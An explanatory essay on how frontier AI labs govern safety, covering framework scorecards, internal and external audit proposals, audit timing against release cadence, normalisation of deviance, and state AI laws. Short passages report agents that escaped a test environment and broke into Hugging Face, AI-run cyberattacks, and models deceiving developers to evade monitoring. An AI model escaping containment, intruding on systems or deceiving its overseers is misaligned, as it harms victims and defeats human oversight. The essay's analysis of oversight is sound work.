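*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the published frameworks of 12 AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if the framework doesn't mention the subject to 100% for exemplary treatment. The total gives equal weight to how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and its governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

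Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The table shows the results for the four controls at six of the companies.

| Company | Board risk committee | Risk officer | Internal audit | External audit | Governance as a whole | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 49% | 34% |
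| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 90% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 25% | 18% |

Decision-making counts for 25% of the governance score. Advice to managers, audit and oversight count for 20% each, culture for 10% and transparency for 5%. The four controls in the table therefore contribute only about 8% of the overall score. If OpenAI set up a perfect internal audit unit and described it in its framework, its overall score would rise by 2.5 points.

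OpenAI scored 90% for its board's safety committee, which can reverse managers' decisions. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and release decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer is supposed to make the decisions or challenge them, two jobs that a bank would give to different people.

Anthropic also promised an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run every test its policy required without assessing the quality of those tests.

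The scores cover only what companies have published in their frameworks, so a zero may mean that a company has a control but did not mention it. Meta, for example, scored 0% for internal audit because its framework doesn't give internal auditors a role in AI safety, but a listed company of its size almost certainly has them. Microsoft scored 50% largely because it stated that its ordinary internal audit also covers its framework. Google DeepMind lost points when it replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", although the councils may still meet as often as before.

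A high score can also be misleading, since a company may not do what it has promised. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed to sharing test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them.

Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which named no board risk committee and still included the promise to pause. By October 2026 the company had a board committee for safety and risk and had withdrawn the promise, so a new assessment would probably raise one of its scores and lower another. The assessors were also not entirely independent. They disclose that they work or worked for SaferAI, and that this nonprofit had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third.

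Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 25% or less on governance, and Anthropic scored about twice that. This suggests that having an established parent company does not give an AI unit better controls. The older companies may have seen no need to describe controls they have had for decades, so the scores are weak evidence that the young labs are safer. But formalisation means writing rules down and following them, and the young labs have at least written down more.

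A company that combined the best governance rules from the 12 frameworks would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Combining the best risk analysis in the same way would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet, whereas good governance practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. For example, nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a model will escape its developer's control, but labs could learn from banks how to run internal audit.

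The labs' scores on policies for staff who raise concerns look more important now that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers. Anthropic scored 90%, partly for promising to protect people who report breaches of its policy. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but included no promise of protection from retaliation.

### What internal auditors would check

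Internal auditing has been a profession since the 1930s, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how to adapt it to AI. Under its proposal, auditors could examine a model, the systems around it or how the company makes decisions about it.

An audit of a model checks whether the company's tests properly measure the model's dangerous abilities and whether its filters block harmful answers. An audit of the surrounding systems might examine who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and whether anyone would notice. An audit of governance examines who approved a release and what they knew at the time. This is the cheapest of the three, but it can miss serious failures. Before hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, the company had suitable policies and a list of known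 risks, but it had not fixed a software flaw it knew about.

In choosing who audits its risk controls, a lab has to weigh independence against secrecy. Its own employees understand its systems and can keep its secrets in-house, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. Engineers who move into audit also shouldn't review their own recent work. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the lab has to share more sensitive information with it. Gomez and colleagues lean towards a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists when necessary.

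A young company can hire outside auditors at first and bring the work in-house later. The British online bank Monzo outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018, then used a mix of its own staff and outside auditors, and by 2024 was doing most of the work itself.

Auditors who see only policies and organisation charts can report what managers intended, but to find out whether a control works, they also need interviews, accident records and technical logs, and sometimes access to the model. Anyone with access to the weights could leak them, though labs can reduce this danger with secure rooms and short, supervised sessions. OpenAI similarly let Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, inspect the private reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate.

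Internal auditors in most industries review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues doubt that this is often enough for AI. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used Claude. By November, it had found a campaign in which AI did most of the work. An auditor who had planned the year's checks in August would have prepared for the earlier kind of attack.

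They also consider audits every three or six months, rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks, and continuous automatic checks. More frequent audits give fresher results but take staff away from other work, including safety work.

### Auditors from outside the company

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, now campaigns for independent audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit. At the higher levels, auditors have more access and rely less on trusting the company.

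| Level | What the auditors do | Duration | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one AI system and mostly believe what the company tells them | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Repeat some of the company's tests, read internal records and interview staff | Several months | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Monitor the whole company and examine anything that worries them | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
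| 4 | Look for deliberate deception, with surprise inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

They recommended the first level for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 only the first was practical. They thought the third might be ready by early 2027, and the fourth by late 2027, if investment began soon.

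The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the obstacle. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Qualified auditors are probably scarcer than money, and many of the people who understand frontier models work for the labs or hope to. An auditor who relies on one lab for most of its income also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. At the third level, they also want someone other than the lab to pay for the audit.

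They also argue that auditors should assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can give the wrong impression of the rest of the company. An auditor might find that a lab's chatbot reliably refuses to help hackers, while the lab's own engineers use a stronger model with no such filter. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped from a test environment, so an audit of the products OpenAI was selling would not have covered them.

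### One audit and six models

If a lab releases a major model every two months and has one audit a year, the auditors examine only one of the year's six models. If they test the January model, its successor comes out in March, and for the next ten months the lab's newest model is always one they haven't examined. Working quickly helps only a little, because an eight-week audit that begins on release day ends less than a week before the next model comes out.

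The actual pace of releases varies. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of about 110 days between major releases, or just over three a year. Google has been releasing a new Gemini model about once a month, though some were much less important than others.

The lab could pay for an audit of every model. Six audits at Brundage's first level would cost roughly $1.8–3.6 million a year. Audits at the second level take months, so several would overlap, and the same safety staff would have to answer questions from all of them.

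The auditors could instead examine the process that produces the models. Suppose the lab requires five checks before each release, for a total of 30 over the year, and the auditors find records of only 27. The three missing checks were for two models released within days of a rival's launch. The auditors would then have learned that the lab skips checks when it feels threatened, which they could not have found by testing one model thoroughly.

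But assessors could find all 30 records in order and still miss a dangerous model. If the lab's test for biological weapons risk is too easy to pass, staff can run it correctly six times and approve a dangerous model each time. To find out whether the process works, someone independent has to test at least some of the models.

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examine major releases and accidents when they happen, and use software to watch for changes that could happen on any day.

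This schedule depends on governance changing slowly, as Gomez and colleagues also expect, but OpenAI's has often changed quickly. If the company continued to reorganise about every six weeks, as it did for much of 2026, an annual audit would have to cover eight or nine organisation charts as well as six models. An auditor who interviewed the head of safety systems in June would have found somebody else in the job by August. Auditors might do better to follow a task, such as combining the results of different safety tests, and ask who is doing it now. If nobody can answer, they have found a problem without having to test a model.

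### Companies that followed their procedures

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lab could complete every safety process and still drift towards catastrophe. It draws on the history of NASA and Boeing, which had mature procedures and still lost spacecraft and aircraft. Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety rule because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger.

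For years before the Challenger accident, engineers recorded damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Every safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. By then, people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe.

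A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Challenger disaster happened on the space shuttle programme's 25th flight. Even if every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there was about a 38% chance that the first 24 would all be safe. Similarly, a lab with a 5% chance of a serious accident at each of six releases in a year would have about a 74% chance of getting through the year without one, and its managers might well take that record as proof that their tests were excellent.

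At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and confusing instruments kept the operators from understanding what was happening. They had grown used to handling small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them, so warnings never reached the people who could have acted on them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification for the US aviation regulator. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing had pointed to the software's good record in a military tanker, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways.

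The Boeing case fits AI best, because the labs write their own safety rules, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. The Challenger case fits less well, partly because engineers could measure a damaged seal, while it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or a harmless mistake. NASA also had long-standing rules, while the labs are still writing theirs, so it is hard to tell whether a lab's change to its rules is a dangerous departure or a sensible correction. And OpenAI slowed Astra because it could not rule out a danger, while NASA's managers launched Challenger without ruling one out.

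All three cases are also disasters, chosen because investigators documented them well. The sample excludes airlines and power stations that have run safely for decades with similar procedures. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how this kind of failure happens, not how often. They also concede that they cannot prove the labs are drifting, and that AI labs discuss their risks much more openly than NASA or Boeing did. To distinguish learning from drift, they would check whether a lab changes its rules after new safety findings or after a rival's progress.

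The objection is strongest against controls that exist only on paper. Kroll and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", meaning safety rituals that nobody has shown to reduce accidents, and they count some audits of individual models among these. But they recommend senior safety staff and rewards for stubborn critics. Barkett and colleagues want safety teams that can stop a release and do not report to the managers who want it. NASA's safety engineers reported to the managers under pressure to launch. OpenAI's safety staff report to an executive who also runs research, though the board's committee can overrule her.

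Research on "high-reliability organisations" gives more reason for hope. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. A carrier has thick manuals and a strict hierarchy, but a junior sailor who sees something on the deck can stop a landing. In busy periods, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision. Sailors come and go often, so the Navy relies more on continual training than on long experience.

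So written procedures need not make people careless, as long as everyone keeps looking for trouble and has the authority to act on it. The example of aircraft carriers is also encouraging for labs full of new employees who are used to ignoring rank. But a carrier crew practises the same landing thousands of times and usually discovers a mistake within seconds, while a lab may practise on one model and release another, and some mistakes could take months to appear. Labs can also lose customers to faster competitors, a pressure the Navy doesn't face.

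A good safety record can be partly due to luck. The US military's control of nuclear weapons had never led to an accidental nuclear war, but in 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan described a series of dangerous near misses. Independent auditors are useful partly because near misses leave records that they can examine.

### Laws and stock market rules

Investors and governments are now pushing the labs to become more formal. Companies with shares on a US exchange must follow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the company's financial reports. Starting with the second annual report after listing, managers must also assess the company's controls over financial reporting, and at large companies an outside auditor must give an opinion on those controls.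 Anthropic listed in November 2026, so its first assessment should be due in early 2028. OpenAI will not face these duties until it lists.

These rules protect investors from false accounts. An auditor would check whether Anthropic had charged customers correctly for an agent's work, not whether the agent had done something dangerous. The rules may still help with safety indirectly, because a company that must record who approved a $50 million payment can more easily record who approved a model. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit unit, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, does not.

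State laws deal with AI safety more directly. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
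| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The main duties in California's and Illinois's laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold OpenAI and Anthropic passed long ago. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) was amended after the governor objected that the original bill was too vague. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they give the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)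 reports that the final law left out the third-party audits in earlier drafts and lowered the fines.

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out its safety rules. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

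Illinois chose mainly to audit the process, but it also requires a public report on each new or substantially modified model. Every three months, large developers must normally also send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed in models they use internally. At six models a year, the auditor would therefore have written records of each release and of some of what happened before it.

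Illinois's 72-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents, which are narrowly defined. A loss of control, or unauthorised access to a model's weights, counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has become real, for example in a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report a similar one.

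The Illinois law's penalties are small for companies of this size. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's recent revenue, and $3 million for each later one, or about 23 minutes. A bad audit report might cost a lab more if it frightened investors or the banks and hospitals that buy its products.

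A lab also writes much of the standard the auditor will apply. Illinois requires each company to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets the company decide which risks are too high and what to do about them. An auditor can check whether a lab kept a promise to stop training a model that fails a particular test, but a lab that promised only that it "may consider" stopping can continue training and still pass the audit.
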